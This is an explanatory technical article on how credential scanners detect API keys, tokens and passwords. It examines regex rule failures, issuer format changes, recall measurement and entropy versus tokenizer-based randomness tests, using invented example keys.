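# How well secret detectors catch credentials they were not designed for

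## What secret detectors do, and four ways a credential can be unfamiliar

A credential, or secret, is a value that grants access to whoever holds it. Passwords are the most familiar kind. Software also uses API keys, which one program presents to another to use its services; access tokens, which let a program act for a user who has already logged in; and private keys, which a server or a person uses to prove identity. If a key leaks into a public code repository, a log file or a chat message, a stranger can use it as well as its owner can.

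Secret detectors, or scanners, are programs that search text and report strings that look like credentials, so that someone can remove or revoke them before they are misused. Companies run them over source code, build logs and chat, and lately over what AI agents (language models that act through tools) write and send. Most detectors began as a list of credential formats that their authors already knew. How well they catch other credentials depends on how they examine text and on what makes those credentials unfamiliar.

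### Five credentials

All the strings below are invented, and so is Orkney, a mail service.

| Kind | Example | What marks it as a credential |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer-prefixed key | `ork_7Qm2ZtV9xLc4RbN8sHd3` | The prefix `ork_`, which only Orkney uses |
| Bare hexadecimal key | `c41f0a9be27d5836f09c3be1748ad265` | Nothing in the string itself |
| Human password | `Maple-Tuesday-58` | Nothing in the string itself |
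| Private key block | `-----BEGIN PRIVATE KEY-----`, then many lines of random-looking characters, then `-----END PRIVATE KEY-----` | The header and footer |
| Connection string | `postgres://reports:heron42lake@db.example.com:5432/sales` | The layout: the password sits between a colon and an @ sign |

The issuer of a credential is the service that creates and accepts it. Some issuers design their keys to be recognisable. The code-hosting service GitHub used to issue many tokens as 40 hexadecimal characters, which it acknowledged were indistinguishable from SHA hashes, the fingerprints that version-control software attaches to every saved change. Its newer tokens start with a short prefix such as `ghp_` and end with a six-character checksum, which lets a scanner reject a made-up token without contacting anyone. The prefix includes an underscore because ordinary Base64, a common way of writing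 arbitrary data in 64 printable characters, does not use one, so random data rarely matches the prefix.

The Orkney key is issuer-specific. A generic secret has no issuer-specific format, but it may still have a fixed layout. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 issuer-specific patterns and ten generic ones, mostly for private keys and database connection strings, which have a fixed layout whoever made them. Passwords have no fixed layout, and GitHub uses an AI model instead of patterns to detect them. Lalanne, writing for the scanning company GitGuardian, estimated that generic secrets make up almost half of what the company finds.

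### From text to report

Take one line from a build log:

```
09:14:07 deploy commit=3f9a1c07be52d8846a0e97c1f5b24d60837ea9bc MAIL_KEY=ork_7Qm2ZtV9xLc4RbN8sHd3 DB_PASSWORD=changeme
```

A detector first picks candidates, the strings that later stages will accept or reject. The open-source scanner *detect-secrets* does this in three ways, and each would pick a different string here. A pattern rule, a regular expression written for one format, matches the Orkney key (`ork_` followed by twenty letters or digits). An entropy check, which measures how evenly a string uses its characters, picks the long hexadecimal string after `commit=`. A keyword check picks `changeme` because the variable name contains the word "password", whatever the value looks like.

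Some pattern rules check only the format of a value, while others also require the issuer's name nearby. *SecretSifter* (2026), a scanner for live web traffic, has 134 rules of the first kind and 52 of the second. A bare hexadecimal key needs the second kind, because the format alone would also match many of the hashes in a repository.

Some text never reaches this stage. To save time, Gitleaks, another open-source scanner, runs a rule only if one of the rule's keywords appears in the text. GitGuardian's scanner mostly skips certain file types, such as HTML, because they yield many false alarms and few real secrets.

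The detector then filters the candidates. GitGuardian's *Secrets Detection Engine* sorts its filters into seven families, which cover the randomness of the value, its resemblance to natural language, known placeholders, references to code, the surrounding text, the presence of the issuer's name, and internal structure such as checksums. On the log line, the placeholder list removes `changeme`, and the hexadecimal string is removed because the word "commit" marks it as a hash. The Orkney key passes. But if the team really did leave the database password as `changeme`, the filter has discarded a working credential. GitGuardian applies more filters to less distinctive formats, so passwords have to pass the most.

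Detectors filter so heavily because most candidates are not real secrets. For *SecretBench*, Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023) collected 97,479 candidates from 818 public code repositories and inspected them by hand. Only 15,084, fewer than one in six, were real.

Some detectors then verify the remaining candidates by asking the issuer whether the key works. Finally, the detector reports the key to a person, redacts it (the log then shows `MAIL_KEY=[REDACTED]`), or blocks the text from going out. A false alarm does more harm when it blocks somebody's work than when it adds a line to a report, so operators set a higher threshold for blocking. GitHub blocks only the most recent versions of a token, because older formats produce more false positives.

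### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a collection of text contains 200 real credentials, and a detector reports 180 strings.

| | Real credential | Not a credential |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 150 true positives | 30 false positives |
| Not reported | 50 misses (false negatives) | Not counted |

Nobody counts the last cell, since nearly every word in the text would belong there. Precision is the share of reported strings that are real: 150 / 180, or 83 percent. Recall is the share of real credentials that the detector reports: 150 / 200, or 75 percent. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

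F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.833 × 0.75 / (0.833 + 0.75) ≈ 0.79

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. If there were 200 credentials to find and a detector reported only ten strings, all of them real, its precision would be 100 percent and its recall 5 percent. The ordinary average of those is 52.5 percent, while F1 is below 10 percent.

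The table depends on two choices. The first is what counts as finding a credential that occurs many times. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) computed recall both strictly, requiring the detector to find each occurrence in its own file and line, and leniently, accepting one detection anywhere in the repository. The lenient count suits an operator who plans to revoke the key, but redaction requires the strict count because a single missed copy still exposes the key.

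The other choice is who decides whether a string is a real secret. The SecretBench team decided by reading the code, without testing whether any key worked. They asked the developers who had committed 200 of the secrets to check the labels. Of the 56 who replied, 44 agreed with the label, six disagreed and six were unsure. A difference of a point or two between detectors may therefore reflect only disagreement about the labels.

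### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

The mildest kind of unfamiliarity is a known format in a new context. The detector has a rule for the credential, and the credential is intact, but the surrounding text differs from what the rule's author expected. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, points out that a regular expression matches a credential together with its surroundings. Rule authors usually test a new rule on a key in double quotes after an equals sign, but in real files the same key also appears in YAML and JSON configuration, inside a URL, or as a bare argument to a function.

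Many rules match a key only if no letter, digit or underscore touches it. If a log writes its line breaks as the two characters `\n`, the Orkney key appears as `\nork_7Qm2ZtV9xLc4RbN8sHd3`, and the letter n touches the key, so the rule misses it. Semgrep's *Secrets Story* (2025) gives examples of real leaked keys hidden this way by escaped line breaks, terminal colour codes and the `%20` that stands for a space in web addresses. Rules can also miss a key because an expected word is absent. A rule for keys from the AI company DeepSeek may require "deepseek" just before the key, but developers often reach DeepSeek through OpenAI's software and name the variable `openai_api_key`.

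A credential format is novel to a detector that has no rule for it and saw no examples of it in training. The format may come from a new issuer, but it can also have been in use for years. Detectors regularly gain new rules; GitHub added 24 secret types in November 2025 (*Secret scanning updates*, 2025) and 28 detectors from 15 providers in March 2026 (*Secret scanning pattern updates*, 2026). Those providers included Snowflake and Vercel, neither of which is a new company. An established issuer can also make its own keys novel by changing their format. GitHub's tokens once used only the characters a–f and 0–9, but the new format uses the whole alphabet and adds a prefix (*Authentication token format updates are generally available*, 2021). A rule that looked for 40 hexadecimal digits would match none of the new tokens.

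Waiting for an update helps with credentials from a new issuer, but not with values that have no format. Any pattern loose enough to match `Maple-Tuesday-58` also matches many file names and headlines, so the detector has to rely on context clues, which can be absent. The *detect-secrets* documentation gives the example `login = "hunter2"`, which the tool misses because its keyword check doesn't cover the name "login". The bare hexadecimal key is random, which makes it only slightly easier to detect because randomness doesn't distinguish it from a hash.

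The remaining kind is a known value that has been encoded, split or cut, so its characters change or go missing. In *Secret Scanning Encoded and Archived Data*, Leon gives the example of Amazon's access keys, which begin with `AKIA`. Base64 encoding turns that prefix into `QUtJQ`, so a rule that looks for `AKIA` misses it.

Adding a rule for `QUtJQ` would be a poor fix because Base64 converts three characters at a time, so the result depends on where the key starts. In Leon's sample, a variable name precedes the key, and `AKIA` is encoded within `BBS0lB`. It is better to decode the text before searching it. Gitleaks can do this for three encodings, but the feature is off by default in version 8.26.

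A credential can also be split up or cut short without being encoded. A private key spans many lines, and *detect-secrets* lists multi-line secrets among the things it will not prevent. A log that shortens long values might keep `ork_7Qm2ZtV9` and drop the rest, which leaves too few characters for a rule that requires twenty after the prefix. A fragment still matters if the rest can be guessed, which is easy when only two characters are missing but not when as much is missing as in the Orkney fragment. If a key is split across two messages, anyone who reads both has the whole key.

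A credential can be unfamiliar in more than one of these ways. For example, Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, encodes its secrets in Base64, and the encoded value may come from an issuer for which nobody has written a rule.

### What one recall figure conceals

Suppose the 200 credentials in the earlier count break down as follows (the numbers are again invented).

| Credentials | Present | Found | Recall |
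|---|---|---|---|
| Known format, usual context | 120 | 118 | 98% |
| Known format, new context | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| New issuer's format | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| No format | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Encoded, split or cut | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All | 200 | 150 | 75% |

The 75 percent mostly reflects the first row. If the developers repair the rules so that the detector catches all 30 credentials in new contexts, overall recall rises to 80 percent, but the detector still misses 16 of the 20 keys from new issuers. Suppose a company that tries out many young services also has 200 credentials, of which 80 come from new issuers, 40 have no format, 20 are encoded or cut, 20 sit in new contexts and 40 are ordinary. With the same recall in every row, the original detector would find about 85 of them, or 42 percent.

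Real test collections are lopsided too. Of the 15,084 true secrets in SecretBench, 5,789 are private keys and 150 are passwords. A detector that missed every password would lose one percentage point of recall, while one that found only private keys would have 38 percent recall. Under the lenient count of Basak and colleagues, where each distinct secret in a repository counts once, private keys make up 2,800 of 4,457 secrets, and the detector that found only private keys would reach 63 percent.

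A larger sample does not solve this problem. A pattern rule tends to match all the keys of a given type or none of them, so testing a thousand more Orkney keys adds little to what the first few showed. Mishra therefore treats 400 generated credentials of ten types as ten observations.

SecretBench also omits some credentials. Basak and colleagues chose its repositories with 761 patterns, 751 of which came from an existing scanner, and then ran two existing scanners to collect the candidates. A credential that neither scanner picked up is not in the dataset, so missing it does not lower a detector's measured recall.

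## Why pattern rules catch fixed formats and miss new ones

A pattern rule describes one credential format so exactly that little else matches it. A credential that departs from the description in a single respect goes unreported. Semgrep describes a typical rule for DeepSeek keys, which as one regular expression would read:

```
deepseek.{0,40}\bsk-[a-f0-9]{32}\b
```

The pattern matches the word "deepseek", then up to forty characters of any kind, then `sk-` and exactly 32 hexadecimal digits. Each `\b` is a word boundary, a position with a letter, digit or underscore on one side and any other character, or nothing, on the other.

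| Part | In this rule | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | `deepseek`, at most 40 characters before the key | A new context, where the word is missing or comes later |
| Prefix | `sk-` | A new format with another prefix; encoding |
| Character class | `[a-f0-9]` | A new format with other characters; encoding |
| Length | `{32}` | A new format of another length; a key that someone has split or cut |
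| Boundary | `\b` on both sides | A new context, where a letter, digit or underscore touches the key |

The rule reports a key only if all five parts match. A password has no fixed format, so a rule for passwords has little to match except the keyword.

The rule for DeepSeek keys requires the word "deepseek" because OpenAI's older keys also begin with `sk-`. But the rule misses a key if the word is absent, as when a developer names the variable `openai_api_key`, or if it comes after the key, as in `OpenAI(api_key="sk-...", base_url="https://api.deepseek.com")`. Searching the whole file for the word would solve only the second case. Requiring a keyword also doesn't always prevent false alarms. Basak and colleagues found that TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, reported `add-a-file-using-the-` as a GitLab token. The string is part of the address of a GitLab help page, so the word "gitlab" was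 close by.

Some credentials work only in pairs, and each half serves as a kind of keyword for the other. GitHub alerts on such a pair only if both halves are in the same file.

### When an issuer changes its format

In April, GitHub (2026) announced a new format for installation tokens, which apps and automated build jobs use to act on repositories. The old tokens had 40 characters, `ghs_` followed by 36 letters or digits. The new ones have about 520 characters and consist of `ghs_`, the app's ID, an underscore and a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is three encoded strings joined by dots. GitHub warned that a pattern such as `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}` may not match the new tokens. The pattern requires 36 letters or digits in a row after the prefix, but the underscore after the app's ID comes sooner than that.

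A looser pattern can fail less noticeably, by matching only part of a token. Semgrep says scanners commonly use one pattern for all of GitHub's tokens, which allows letters, digits and underscores and any length from 36 to 255 characters. (GitHub (2021) had told developers to plan for tokens of up to 255 characters.) Because the pattern doesn't allow dots, it can match a new installation token only up to the first dot. That may be enough to trigger an alert, and whoever reads the alert can revoke the token. But a redactor would remove only the matched part and leave most of the credential in the text.

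GitHub started issuing `ghs_` tokens in a new format on 27 April. In May GitHub (2026) recommended the pattern `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9\.\-_]{36,}`, which allows dots, hyphens and underscores and sets no maximum length. GitGuardian's *Detection Engine Updates Version 2.181* (2026), which includes the notes for earlier releases, lists a fix on 13 October for longer `ghs_` tokens that its scanner had been missing.

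Providers routinely change their key formats. When OpenAI replaced its user-level keys with project keys that begin `sk-proj-`, *Update OpenAI detector* (rgmz, 2024) revised TruffleHog's rule to match them. GitHub (2025) updated its own detector for a new Azure DevOps token format. Between late September and late November 2026, GitGuardian added or revised rules for new formats from Mistral, Docker, Alchemy and PostHog. A scanner that adds a new rule must also keep the old one, because existing keys often still work after the change.

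### Narrow rules and catch-all rules

A rule's author can loosen it so that it still matches after such changes. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) wrote six rules for the credential shapes most common in its own benchmark, and one of them, `\b[0-9a-f]{32}\b`, is an extreme example of a loose rule. It needs no prefix or keyword, so it finds the bare hexadecimal key from the earlier examples, whoever issued it. It also matches every MD5 hash in the repository, since those have 32 hexadecimal digits too.

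A catch-all rule can find new formats by relying on variable names instead, so it depends on what the developer named the variable. Debian's *generic.toml*, a test configuration from Gitleaks 8.26, contains one that matches a word such as "key", "token", "secret" or "auth", followed by an assignment sign and a value of 10 to 150 characters. The value must also have a Shannon entropy of at least 3.5 bits per character. This rule would catch `MAIL_KEY=ork_7Qm2ZtV9xLc4RbN8sHd3` even if no one had written a rule for Orkney keys. It would miss the same key if the developer had called the variable `MAIL_LOGIN`.

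Basak and colleagues compared nine tools, as a later section describes, and traced many of the false alarms to generic expressions. One scanner, Whispers, looked for names ending in "key" or "token". It reported placeholders such as `testkey` and still missed real keys where the word appeared elsewhere or not at all. GitHub lists alerts from its generic patterns separately because more of them are false, and it stops at 5,000 per repository. Even a rule for one issuer can produce many false alarms if the key format is not distinctive. In May 2026, GitGuardian reported that it had raised the precision of its rule for Hunter API keys from about 9 percent to about 100 percent. Its release note does not give the effect on recall.

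Semgrep argues that narrower rules can improve recall as well as reduce false alarms. GitHub's personal access tokens have exactly 36 characters after `ghp_`, none of them underscores. So few other strings fit this format that a rule can omit word boundaries, which lets it also find tokens with letters directly next to them. The shared pattern, which allows 36 to 255 characters, matches too much random data to omit boundaries.

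Semgrep searched public code for keys that scanners would miss because of boundary or keyword requirements, and found hundreds that still worked. None of the other scanners it tried detected the GitHub tokens among them. These failures expose real accounts, but the search doesn't measure how common the failures are, because Semgrep sells a competing scanner and went looking for them.

A narrow rule without boundaries is therefore good at catching a known format in a new context but often misses a changed format. Most rule libraries keep the boundaries. GitLab's *Reduce FP in secret detection by adding word boundaries* gives the example of a made-up key that a scanner should ignore inside a long run of other letters but report in quotation marks after `password=`. When loose rules for Meta's tokens produced a surge of false positives, GitLab's *Add word boundaries to Meta tokens* added a `\b`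 before the token and a list of characters allowed after it. GitLab took that list from existing rules, and a list of this kind has a serious gap.

### Testing each rule against its own expression

In the boundary-mutation study of September 2026, Mishra systematically varied the text around a credential, which rule authors' own tests seldom do. The study mainly tested the secret scanner in GitHub Autopilot, an open-source program that Mishra wrote. The scanner has 43 rules and an entropy check for strings that no rule matches.

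For each rule, a program generated random strings from the rule's own regular expression, so the rule was meant to match every string. The program then placed each string in a line of source code. Ten contexts varied the surrounding text: assignments with double quotes, single quotes or no quotes; YAML, JSON and environment files; a function argument; a list; a web address; and extra spaces. Two more contexts used credentials that ended in an underscore or a hyphen, where the rule allowed it.

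Mishra used 24 of the 43 rules, with 120 strings per rule in each applicable context. Mishra excluded the other 19 because 12 require a keyword and could not match in neutral surroundings, and seven match fixed structures such as private key headers. For each string, the program recorded whether the credential's own rule fired, another rule fired, only the fallback fired, or nothing fired.

An early version of the test named its variables `SECRET` and found 100 percent detection everywhere. The name had triggered Autopilot's generic keyword rules, which hid any misses by the rules under test. Mishra then renamed the variables `cfg_value`.

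| Context | Own rule fired | Only the fallback fired | Nothing fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary contexts | 99.76–99.97% | at most 0.14% | at most 0.24% |
| Credential ends in an underscore | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Credential ends in a hyphen | 52.33% | 23.17% | 24.50% |

The hyphen row is an average over just five rules, since only those allow a final hyphen. All five were affected.

The cause is `\b`, which matches only at a word boundary. After a letter or digit, it matches only if no letter, digit or underscore follows, which is what the author wanted. But a hyphen is not a word character, so after a hyphen `\b` matches only if a letter, digit or underscore follows. When a key in quotation marks ends in a hyphen, the next character is a quotation mark, so the match fails.

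How badly a rule fails on keys ending in a hyphen depends on its length condition. The rules for SendGrid, an email service, and for Google Cloud require exactly 43 and 35 characters at the end, and they caught none of these keys. The rules for OpenAI keys, JWTs and Google OAuth tokens set only a minimum length, so the search can drop the hyphen and end the match one character earlier, at the boundary between a letter and the hyphen. Those rules fired on 84 to 89 percent of the strings in the main run, and on 92.5 to 98.3 percent in ten further runs with other random lengths. But each match leaves out the final hyphen, so a developer who tests the reported key and finds that it doesn't work may take the alert for a false one.

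The fallback caught the Google Cloud keys but reported them at medium severity instead of high. SendGrid keys went unreported because the fallback matches only unbroken quoted strings without dots, and every SendGrid key contains two dots.

### How often a key ends in a hyphen

If an issuer picks a key's last character at random from the 64 in web-safe Base64, one key in 64 ends in a hyphen. On that assumption, Mishra calculates that Autopilot silently misses one SendGrid key in 64, downgrades one Google Cloud key in 64, and fails to match about one Google OAuth token in 591.

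The assumption can be wrong for JWTs. A common type, HS256, ends in a 256-bit signature. Base64 encodes six bits per character, so the first 42 characters hold 252 bits and the 43rd holds the remaining four, padded with two zeros. The value of that last character is therefore always a multiple of four. A hyphen has the value 62, which is not a multiple of four, so an HS256 token never ends in one. The longer HS384 signature fills its 64 characters exactly, so its last character can be a hyphen, and Autopilot's rule fails on about one HS384 token in 548.

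The same arithmetic casts doubt on the SendGrid figure. After `SG.`, a SendGrid key has parts of 22 and 43 characters, the lengths of 16 and 32 bytes in unpadded Base64. If SendGrid makes its keys by encoding random bytes, the last character can never be a hyphen and the silent miss never happens. Mishra generated strings from the rule rather than examining keys that SendGrid had issued, and acknowledges that the rates change if issuers don't draw the final character evenly.

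A rule can also miss keys just because its character class is too narrow. Semgrep's *detected-sendgrid-api-key* rule allows letters, digits and hyphens in the last 43 characters of a SendGrid key, but not underscores. If those characters come from the 64-character alphabet that includes underscores, the rule misses about half of all keys.

Final hyphens also cause misses in practice. Semgrep found a leaked NVIDIA key that ended in a hyphen, and some scanners had missed such keys for this reason. *Fix broken regular expressions causing false negatives* (Cohen, 2024) repaired GitLab rules that missed certain passwords ending in a hyphen. It also removed a test that had been failing 20 to 27 percent of the time. Cohen doesn't give the cause, but if the test drew 14 to 20 keys at random, at least one would end in a hyphen that often.

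### A repair that broke two rules

Mishra tried two replacements for the final `\b`. The first was `(?=[^\w-]|$)`, which requires the next character to be neither a word character nor a hyphen. With this change, all five rules caught every key that ended in a hyphen. On 292,527 lines of real code, the scanner produced the same 67 findings as before, so the change appeared to have no downside.

Mishra then added a case where the key ends in a letter and is directly followed by a hyphen, as when someone appends `-suffix`. The original rules caught these keys. With the replacement, the SendGrid and Google Cloud rules caught none of them, because the new condition doesn't allow a hyphen after the key, even when the hyphen isn't part of it. The three rules with flexible lengths still caught them, because they can match the suffix too and end at the quotation mark.

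The replacement that worked, `(?![A-Za-z0-9_])`, rejects a match only when a letter, digit or underscore follows the key. It passed all the tests, including the extra one. Someone who tested only the original twelve contexts would have accepted both replacements.

### Gitleaks and TruffleHog

Mishra also tested two scanners by other developers on the same contexts. These scanners name their rules differently, so Mishra recorded which rule each one applied to a credential in the standard position, then checked whether that rule also fired elsewhere. If a scanner missed a credential type even in the standard position, Mishra counted it as a gap in coverage.

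Final hyphens did not reduce detection by Gitleaks 8.21.2, but its detection rate fell to 33 percent when the credential was a bare function argument. In that position, it missed every credential of six of the nine types it covered: keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, npm, Stripe and SendGrid, and JWTs. For example, it reported an Amazon key in `cfg = "AKIA..."` but missed the key in `f(AKIA...)`.

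Their rules end in a list of characters that may follow the credential. Semgrep has the same list in a rule it took over from Gitleaks:

```
(?:['|\"|\n|\r|\s|\x60|;]|$)
```

This permits quotation marks, line breaks, spaces, backticks, semicolons and the end of the text. It also permits vertical bars, which probably began as "or" signs but are ordinary characters inside square brackets. Mishra tried sixteen possibilities for what follows the key, and Gitleaks rejected eight: the comma, the closing parenthesis, bracket and brace, the ampersand, the slash, the angle bracket and the question mark. A key in the middle of a web address is usually followed by an ampersand, and an unquoted key in a list by a comma.

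The rules for the three unaffected types, two kinds of GitHub token and Slack bot tokens, have no such list. In Debian's *github.go*, a copy of older Gitleaks source code, the GitHub rule matches `ghp_` followed by 36 letters or digits, with no condition on the text before or after.

TruffleHog 3.82.13 had no boundary failures on the types it covered, but it covered the fewest, six of ten, when each credential stood alone in a file. Testing credentials alone caused part of that gap. TruffleHog never reported a lone AWS access key ID, but always reported it once the matching secret access key was in the file. Across all the types in a further experiment, detection was 67 percent for lone credentials, 83 percent with their companions, 100 percent when one file held several credentials, and 83 percent in a realistic settings file. Ignoring half a pair is reasonable in a code repository, where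 the other half is often nearby, but riskier for text that arrives in pieces, because the scanner may never read both halves together.

It is unclear whether later releases of Gitleaks have corrected the list. The test configuration from version 8.26 still uses it, but that is not the default rule file. Help Net Security reported in March 2026 that Gitleaks' creator no longer had full control of the project and had started a successor, Betterleaks. According to Aikido Security, which employs the creator, existing Gitleaks configurations work in Betterleaks unchanged, so a team that reuses its own old rules will also keep their lists of permitted characters. Mishra applied the repairs to Autopilot only in memory during the experiment and did not change the published code.

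GitGuardian, which Mishra did not test, has fixed a similar weakness. Its release of 27 November 2026 extended many rules, including those for GitHub, npm, Supabase and DeepSeek, to catch credentials followed directly by punctuation.

### Every format scored 0 or 1

Mishra also compared the three scanners on the same collection of 400 credentials, 40 each of ten types, and 700 lines without credentials. The collection had two versions, which differed in how realistic the credentials were.

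| Scanner | Recall, format-only credentials | Recall, structurally valid credentials |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Autopilot | 100% | 100% |
| Gitleaks 8.21.2 | 80% | 90% |
| TruffleHog 3.82.13 | 60% | 60% |

Gitleaks gained ten points because its JWT rule checks the token's internal structure and had correctly rejected random characters formatted like a JWT. Autopilot's rules check only prefix, characters and length. This helped it reach full recall, but it also produced 17 false positives, while the other two detectors produced none.

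These averages combine sixty separate results, one for each combination of credential type, scanner and version of the collection. In each result, the scanner found either all forty credentials of that type or none. TruffleHog's 60 percent therefore means that it found every credential of six types and none of the other four, not that a given credential had a 60 percent chance of detection. An operator who used only those four types would have had no credentials detected by TruffleHog.

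The comparison rests on only ten observations per scanner. Autopilot found four types that TruffleHog missed, and TruffleHog found none that Autopilot missed. A split this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight, so Mishra, who wrote Autopilot, does not rank the scanners, even though Autopilot found more types.

The false-alarm figures should also be treated with caution. On four real projects, Autopilot had the fewest findings per thousand lines, the reverse of its result on the artificial collection. But one of the four was Autopilot's own repository, whose sample keys it was already set to skip. On the other three projects, Autopilot had 10 findings, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27.

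A score of 1 can still hide a rare failure. If one SendGrid key in 64 ends in a hyphen, a random sample of 40 keys has about a 53 percent chance of including none that do. Mishra found the defect by ending every sample key with a hyphen. Testing more random keys would eventually have exposed it too, but could not have revealed a missing rule.

Mishra's method also has that limit, because it takes its test credentials from the scanner's rules, so a format without a rule is never tested. If Autopilot's developers deleted the SendGrid rule, the average in the hyphen test would rise from 52 to 65 percent, even though the scanner would no longer have a rule for any SendGrid key.

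## How entropy and token efficiency judge whether a string is random

A detector that has no rule for Orkney keys may still flag `7Qm2ZtV9xLc4RbN8sHd3` because it looks random. Issuers generate most keys at random, so a test for randomness could catch keys in formats that nobody has listed. Scanners use two measures of randomness. The older and more common is Shannon entropy, which the entropy check in the log example uses. The other is token efficiency, which the scanner Betterleaks introduced in 2026. It depends on how many pieces a language model's tokenizer splits the string into.

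Entropy and token efficiency depend only on the value itself. *Secrets That Survive Everything* therefore recommends entropy for JavaScript on live websites, because build tools rename variables to shorten the code and the `api_key` that a keyword rule looks for may be gone.

### Computing the entropy of a string

The Shannon entropy of a string, in bits per character, is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

The sum runs over the different characters in the string, and p(c) is the share of the string that character c makes up. For example, `changeme`, the database password from the log line, has eight characters. The letter e occurs twice and the other six letters occur once each. Each of the six has a share of 1/8 and adds 1/8 × 3 = 0.375. The letter e has a share of 1/4 and adds 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. The total is 6 × 0.375 + 0.5 = 2.75 bits per character.

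The entropy formula ignores the order of the characters. `changeme` and its shuffled form `gemcehan` both score 2.75 bits, and `abcdefghijklmnop` scores 4 bits, the maximum for sixteen characters. On real code, the entropy fallback in Mishra's scanner falsely flagged a constant that lists the characters allowed unescaped in web addresses. A list like that uses each character once, so it gets the highest possible score for its length.

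### Why short keys fail

A common entropy threshold is 3.5 bits. The Gitleaks test configuration from Debian uses it for generic keys, and so does a detector from the security company BoostSecurity. A string of n characters has a maximum entropy of log₂ n, which it reaches when all its characters differ. Since log₂ 11 is 3.46, no string of eleven characters or fewer can pass, however random it is. The Gitleaks rule captures values of ten or more characters, but it can never report one of ten or eleven. A twelve-character value can reach 3.58, but a single repeated character lowers that to 3.42, and only about a third of random twelve-character strings of letters and digits have no repeats.

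BoostSecurity's documentation gives `aB3$xY9!mK2` as an example of a string its detector would report, with an entropy of about 3.6. The string has eleven different characters, so its entropy is actually 3.46, and the detector would not report it. The same table lists `password123` at about 2.8, but the formula gives 3.28.

Hexadecimal keys do worse, because they have only sixteen digits to draw from and soon repeat some of them.

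| Length | Highest possible entropy, any characters | Average entropy, random hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.00 | 2.59 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 3.21 |
| 32 | 5.00 | 3.61 |
| 40 | 5.32 | 3.70 |

A random 16-digit hexadecimal key therefore scores lower, on average, than `password123`. Most 32-digit keys pass. The bare hexadecimal key from the earlier examples scores exactly 4 bits only because it happens to use every digit twice.

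Raising the entropy threshold soon excludes all hexadecimal keys, because their entropy can't exceed 4 bits at any length. The *Rules Reference* for the scanner sekretbarilo gives a threshold of 4.0 for the scanner's two catch-all rules, which almost no hexadecimal key reaches.

Published entropy figures for a key format can be much higher than these. In *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate 5.92 bits for GitHub's personal access tokens, using the expected frequency of each character across all such tokens. A detector measures only the characters in a single token, so a 40-character token can't score above 5.32 bits.

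### Readable text and hashes that pass

Basak and colleagues give a pair of strings that entropy fails to tell apart:

| String | Length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| `2b95710rD1e6287e69Z8f2E24373449d879b70c7601B3x9` | 47 | 4.115 |
| `ThisIsAReallyLongString` | 23 | 4.089 |

These values come from applying the formula to the strings as printed. The paper gives 4.08 for the key and 4.11 for the phrase, apparently with the two figures swapped. Either way, both strings pass a threshold of 3.5, and no practical threshold would separate them.

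Shannon's estimates for English explain the result. *Information-Theoretical Analysis of Two Shannon's Ciphers* (2016) reports that printed English without spaces has about 4.14 bits per letter if one considers only how often each letter occurs, but about 1 bit if one also uses the preceding text to predict the next letter. Scanners calculate the first kind of entropy, which ignores the order of the letters, so a long run of English scores higher than any hexadecimal key.

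*SantaCoder* (2023) describes how the developers of a code-writing language model used *detect-secrets* to remove keys from its training data. The entropy checks sometimes flagged readable file paths and web addresses, even after the developers adjusted the threshold, and they also flagged hashes. To avoid corrupting files, the developers removed no keys from files where more than 2 percent of lines contained words like "sha" or "hash", so any real keys in those files remained.

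Hashes are harder to handle than phrases because they look random. A 40-digit commit hash averages 3.70 bits of entropy per character, more than a 32-digit key. Basak and colleagues found many commit hashes among the false alarms they inspected. In SecretBench, the category for random strings and harmless identifiers holds 66,690 candidates, more than two-thirds of the total, but only 524 are real secrets.

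### How token efficiency works

In *Rare Not Random*, Zach Rice, the creator of Gitleaks and Betterleaks, proposed replacing entropy with a measure of how unlike ordinary text a string is. The idea came from a Gitleaks user. The measure relies on a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces called tokens before a language model processes it.

1. The tokenizer's developers build its vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this many thousands of times, so common words end up as single tokens.
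2. The scanner runs the finished tokenizer on a candidate string. Familiar text needs few tokens, while a random string breaks into many short ones.
3. The scanner divides the number of characters by the number of tokens. The result is the token efficiency.
4. If the result is 2.5 or more, the scanner discards the string as ordinary text.

The strings below come from Rice, who used OpenAI's tokenizer `cl100k_base`. The last three are labelled as real secrets in a test collection.

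| String | Entropy | Characters | Tokens | Token efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookingatcomputer` | 3.69 | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| `kj2h3f2fuaafewa` | 3.14 | 15 | 11 | 1.4 |
| `e2aa9ae57d893a1` | 3.11 | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| `mcjrx4` | 2.58 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| `U@kkf8fo!!` | 2.72 | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |

With a threshold of 3.5 bits, entropy gets all five strings wrong, accepting the three English words and rejecting the other two. Token efficiency gets all five right. It works on `mcjrx4` because it has no length limit, so a random string of six characters can score as low as one of sixty. It takes longer to calculate than entropy, 11.75 microseconds per string compared with 4.55, but Rice notes that scanners spend most of their time on regular expressions.

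### Tokens in secrets and in ordinary code

Chen and colleagues show the same effect with another tokenizer, DeepSeek Coder's. It splits both a 58-character line of build configuration and a 21-character secret into 17 tokens, so their token efficiencies are 3.4 and 1.2.

The researchers then took 240,000 sequences from the training text of OLMo-1B, a small open language model, and found 847 that the model could reproduce exactly. They picked out by hand 102 that looked like random secrets. They pooled these and calculated their Shannon entropy twice, once counting characters and once counting tokens.

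| | Entropy over characters | Entropy over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | 6.09 | 8.08 |
| Other text | 4.74 | 11.18 |

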